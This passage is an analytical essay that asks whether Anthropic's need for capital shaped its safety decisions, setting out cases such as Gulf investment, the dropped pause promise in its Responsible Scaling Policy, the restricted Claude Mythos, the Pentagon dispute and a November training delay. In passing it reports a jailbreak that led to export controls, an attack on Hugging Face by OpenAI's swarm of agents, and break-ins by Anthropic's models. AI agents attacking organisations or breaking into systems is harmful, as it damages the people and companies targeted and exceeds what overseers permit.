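Amodei distinguished between accepting investment from the region and supporting large AI data centers there. Anthropic would still oppose the data centers, because whoever controls them controls part of the technology, whereas a purely financial investor does not. But he recognized that an investor who might join future rounds has some soft power, and he worried that the largest sums could be hard to get without concessions. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conceding anything,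 and refusing if investors asked for concessions.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined the $13 billion Series F about six weeks after the leak. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, co-led the $30 billion Series G in February 2026. Anthropic did not announce how much either fund invested.

This is the clearest evidence that the need for capital changed what Anthropic was willing to do, because its chief executive gave that need as the reason. Competition also played a part, since OpenAI had already taken money from MGX. The memo doesn't prove that he was right about the need. Bloomberg reported that August that investor demand had pushed the planned Series F from $5 billion to as much as $10 billion, and Anthropic raised $13 billion. It could probably have filled that round without Qatar, though Amodei could not have been sure of this in July, when the company was losing money.

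So far the investments do not seem to have led to the concessions he feared. Anthropic has continued to support limits on exporting advanced chips, even though some Gulf governments would like those limits loosened.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic promised to stop training it until they were, even if that meant losing business and whatever anyone else did.

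Version 3, published in February 2026, removed that promise. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included the change in a list of nine complaints about the company, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. He wrote that the new version "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. He also objected that Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, and that this framework contains nothing binding about how a developer uses its models internally.

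Jared Kaplan told TIME that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors carried on. TIME also reported that the new version still provides for a delay if Anthropic's leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. In a public reply to Calvin, Amodei's defense was that the company needed flexibility.

Anthropic published the revision less than two weeks after announcing its $30 billion Series G, so it was not short of cash. But the change did make its later contracts less risky. In April it promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, which would have been riskier for a company that might have to stop training at any time. Nobody has published evidence that Anthropic had those contracts in mind.

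Anthropic's stated explanation is competition, which is believable but a poor excuse. Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and a firm promise to pause was valuable only because it would hold when pausing was expensive. Anthropic may have learned since then that others were not following its example, or that dangerous capabilities were harder to measure than it had hoped. Either would be an honest reason to change its mind, but this is still the clearest case of Anthropic withdrawing a written safety commitment as the cost of keeping it grew.

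### Holding back the first Claude

The earliest evidence that the need for money did not change Anthropic's conduct is the delayed release of the first version of Claude. Anthropic had trained the model by the spring of 2022 and released it in March 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the release by roughly six months because the technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties. The gap between training and release was closer to a year, so he was presumably counting from when the model could have been ready to sell.

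With hindsight, the delay did great damage to Anthropic's business. ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world in the meantime, and Anthropic has never caught up with it among ordinary consumers. But few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to do so well, and even OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview. Anthropic therefore expected to lose much less by waiting than it did.

Anthropic had also just raised $580 million, so it could afford to delay the release. The case shows that Anthropic would withhold a working product over safety doubts when it had money, patient backers and no large contracts, but this is not evidence of how the company behaves with $900 billion of commitments.

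### Restricting Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding security flaws, to selected organizations so they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. About two months later it released Fable 5, a related model with extra safeguards, to the public and limited Mythos 5 to customers it had vetted. Masnick (2026), of the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the truth lies between appropriate caution and "the greatest marketing hype ever". People in the industry had told him the tool was good and useful but not magical.

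Yang also reports that some observers saw the restriction as marketing. Declaring a model too dangerous to sell advertises how capable it is, and Anthropic raised $65 billion the following month at two and a half times its February valuation. But Amodei lists the delay among the choices that cost Anthropic most.

By restricting access to its best model, Anthropic gave up two months of general sales but gained attention that helped it with investors and large customers. Anthropic was also running short of computing capacity, which could explain the restriction, because it may not have been able to serve a large new model to everyone. If so, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to.

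Events in June suggest that investors don't always push for sales. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic shut off access to them. The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Masnick, Amazon told the government about it. Amazon had about $18 billion in Anthropic and a cloud business that sells Claude, yet by this account its report led Anthropic to take its best products off the market.

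### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

In February 2026, Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to promise in writing that it would respect the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Huxiu reports that the Pentagon refused and that Anthropic lost a contract worth about $200 million.

That was only about 1.4% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the time. The threatened punishment was far larger, because once the Department of War had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk, any company that sold to the military had a reason to avoid Claude.

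Some of Anthropic's investors complained that Amodei would not listen even to experienced technology executives about threats as serious as the Pentagon dispute, according to iFeng's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in The Information. One investor said he was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Amodei had also rejected a director's suggestion to run an advertising campaign about AI's benefits, saying that the questions were more existential this time.

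This refusal is the best evidence that investors could not simply direct Anthropic. The company kept to its stated position despite a foreseeable and possibly severe loss, and against the advice of investors. The refusal may have helped with recruitment and reputation, but a company interested only in those could have pursued them at less risk.

The Pentagon dispute is limited evidence, for two reasons. Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, so it could survive a long dispute. The disagreement was also about how one customer could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic builds the next model. A company can be strict about use and still race ahead on development, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it refused the Pentagon.

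### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, days after Anthropic filed its confidential draft for the IPO, its policy head Marina Favaro and co-founder Jack Clark published a proposal for slowing AI. The same day, Daniela Amodei told a conference that public markets suited the company's need for capital. Favaro and Clark wrote that a slower pace would probably be good, and that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to Yang's account, their support was conditional on a global agreement and a way to verify it. They noted that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and warned that a developer who kept going while others paused might take the lead.

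Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, judged that the article contained some self-examination, some marketing and some genuine belief about where AI was heading. The article did not commit Anthropic to slowing down.

Amodei went further on September 12, when he wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He said he had changed his mind because he had seen progress speed up since the summer and because OpenAI's swarm of agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Of the three steps he proposed, Anthropic took on only one by itself, which was to admit outside evaluators. The second, common limits on the pace of progress, required other companies to take part and governments to help, and the third required agreements with authoritarian states. Amodei argued that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial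 advantage".

That phrase means that under Amodei's September proposal, Anthropic would have to give up very little on its own. This is not necessarily cynical. If every company slows down together, none loses customers to the others, and Amodei may think that no other kind of slowdown would last.

Outsiders noticed the contrast with the company's business plans. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Randall (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, reported that AI-related shares fell on the Monday after the essay. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought investors need not worry unless the companies gave up their share sales, stopped adding compute and stopped training models, and "that's not what they're saying". Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*,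 reported that the pledges had nonetheless unsettled some of the startups that buy from both developers.

On the day Amodei's essay was published, Sam Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it an "ill-advised moment" given the concerns about safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Anthropic went ahead with its own listing. According to Huxiu, some informed people believed the safety debate made a listing more necessary, because a public company has to disclose more and accept more outside scrutiny.

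The comparison is only weak evidence that Anthropic was more eager for money than OpenAI. Postponing a listing does not slow research, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since its run-rate revenue in July was about $40 billion, compared with more than $65 billion for Anthropic. The argument about disclosure also has some merit, because much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's contracts and its models' break-ins comes from its IPO filing.

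### A new model before the listing

A week after Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its IPO to counter GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on September 3. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relied on three unnamed sources. They did not say that Anthropic was speeding up the release or skipping tests, and one said the company was evaluating the model's safety as part of the decision.

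The commercial reasons were strong. Among companies using Ramp, a corporate spending platform, Astra accounted for about 13% of AI spending and Claude Fable for about 8%. On OpenRouter, which routes developers' requests to different models, customers spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the first time in over two and a half years. Potential investors were asking whether Anthropic was losing its lead.

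Shareholders did not all want the same thing. Some of Anthropic's internal discussion was about how to balance spending on new models against improving profits, because rising interest rates had made investors care more about when profits would arrive. Market pressure could have led Anthropic to release either less or more.

Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, according to its announcement, and began its roadshow for investors the next day. Despite the striking timing, Anthropic would have wanted to respond to its rival Astra even without an IPO. It also had about $130 billion, so it didn't need the cash to pay its bills. Fear of losing customers explains the release better than a shortage of money does, although losing customers would also have lowered the price of the shares Anthropic was about to sell.

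Amodei had written in September that slowing down did not mean halting training, so the release did not break a promise. But it shows that his call for a slower pace had not yet made Anthropic give up a launch it wanted before the listing.

### The November delay

On November 24, five days after the shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people. Some feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several employees thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were. She does not separate these views by company, so her report does not establish how common they are at Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company might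 slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and said it had delayed training a recent model.

On November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January for its next generation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay a precaution and denied that any security incident had caused it. The company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

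According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and the pause had delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior people who build its models.

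This is more than Anthropic had offered in September, and other companies did not have to match it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If one leads another by three months, a six-week delay gives up half that lead. Anthropic also owes an average of about $8 billion under its contracts every six weeks, whether or not it is training a new model.

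The delay is weaker evidence about commercial pressure than it might seem. The postponed model would not have earned anything for months, so waiting did not reduce current sales. It could even have increased them, because Anthropic was short of capacity and could use some of the computers freed by the delay to serve customers. The pause on releases is a more direct sacrifice, but Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 only three weeks before it disclosed the pause.

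Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have been relieved that Anthropic was taking precautions, or may have thought that new laws would slow its rivals too. Rumors had also circulated all weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and Amodei's denial of any incident may have calmed people. Anthropic has therefore still not had to defend a delay that made its shares fall.

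None of these reports gives the date of Anthropic's decision to slow down. The decision would be much better evidence that the company resisted financial pressure if it came before Anthropic sold its IPO shares on November 18 than if it came later, when the company already had the money. An earlier decision would mean Anthropic was willing to slow down during the largest share sale in history, though it told the public only afterward.

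Critics had also been pressing the company over safety. Shortly before the shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic needs to recruit people who care about such judgments, so it may also have taken the November measures to protect its reputation.

### What Anthropic promised on its own

The proposals of 2026 are easy to confuse with commitments. The table separates what Anthropic could do alone from what depended on others.

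| Measure | First proposed or announced | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Option to slow or pause worldwide | June | governments and all major developers, with verification |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | September | Anthropic, which has begun |
| Common limits on the pace of progress | September | rivals, with government support |
| Coordination with authoritarian states | September | governments |
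| Pretraining delayed until at least January | November | Anthropic |
| General release of new frontier models paused | November | Anthropic, until it judges its classifiers good enough |
| 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | November | Anthropic, as an experiment |
| 60- to 90-day version of that wait | November | Congress |

Anthropic's own waiting period is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose. He has a reasonable argument for the difference, since a law would also bind his rivals. But Anthropic can also end any of its own measures whenever it likes, and since the revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary pause is not much of a guarantee of what the company will do later.

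Anthropic was slow to lobby for the measures that depend on government. A draft bill that it had given to a few congressional offices leaked in October, and it did not include the pacing proposals. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, explained that the ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. The draft would also have overridden significant parts of state law. After heavy criticism, Amodei wrote in November that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. This was a real change, though critics seem to have influenced it more than investors did.

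### What the cases can show

| Case | Anthropic's finances at the time | Other explanations | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, March 2024 | dependent on Amazon and Google | plan made by early 2023; no written promise | supporters expected more restraint than they got |
| Gulf money, 2025 | losing money, about to raise $13 billion | rivals had taken similar money | the need for capital overcame a stated objection |
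| Promise to pause dropped, February 2026 | had just raised $30 billion | competition; changed beliefs | a written commitment did not last |
| First Claude held back, 2022 | had just raised $580 million | few expected chatbots to sell | restraint when little pressure existed |
| Mythos restricted, April 2026 | growing very fast | publicity; lack of capacity | willingness to delay general sales |
| Pentagon terms refused, February 2026 | had just raised $30 billion | reputation among staff | investors could not dictate a major decision |
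| Model considered in September 2026, before the IPO | about $130 billion on hand | GPT-6 Astra | calls for a slowdown did not stop a launch |
| Training delay disclosed, November 2026 | had just raised over $100 billion, but may have decided earlier | reputation; spare capacity useful elsewhere | a unilateral delay, but a short and affordable one |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also has a mixed view. He thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways the public cannot see.

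Commercial pressure, competition and changed beliefs are hard to separate because Amodei's reasoning connects all three. He wanted Gulf money because rivals' heavy spending had made the frontier expensive, and he wanted to be at the frontier because he believed it would make AI safer. Calvin's list includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". For someone who believes that, a decision that helps the company win is also a safety decision, so an outsider cannot tell which consideration came first. Amodei has since written that his strategy still works to some extent if the company is behind.

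Among frontier developers, Google comes closest to not needing outside money, because it can pay for AI from the profits of its other businesses. It has not shown more restraint than Anthropic. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for its latest model's progress. This suggests that competition would push Anthropic to move fast even if it did not need to raise money. But one comparison cannot settle the matter, because Google has its own shareholders and its leaders may be less worried.

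The public record is also selective. Amodei's list of sacrifices and Calvin's list of lapses both leave out decisions that never became public. If Anthropic had shortened a safety test to meet a launch date, or quietly canceled a profitable product, outsiders would probably not know. The embedded evaluators may eventually be able to report on such choices, but they arrived only in the autumn of 2026.

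The public cases follow a rough pattern. Soon after large raises, Anthropic held back the first Claude, refused the Pentagon, and disclosed the delay to its next model, though it may have decided on that delay earlier. It set aside its objection to Gulf money when it was losing money and needed more. The pattern fits equally well with Amodei's view that a strong balance sheet makes principles easier to keep and with the critics' view that those principles weaken when cash is short. But eight cases are too few to establish either view, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just after raising $30 billion, which doesn't fit the pattern.
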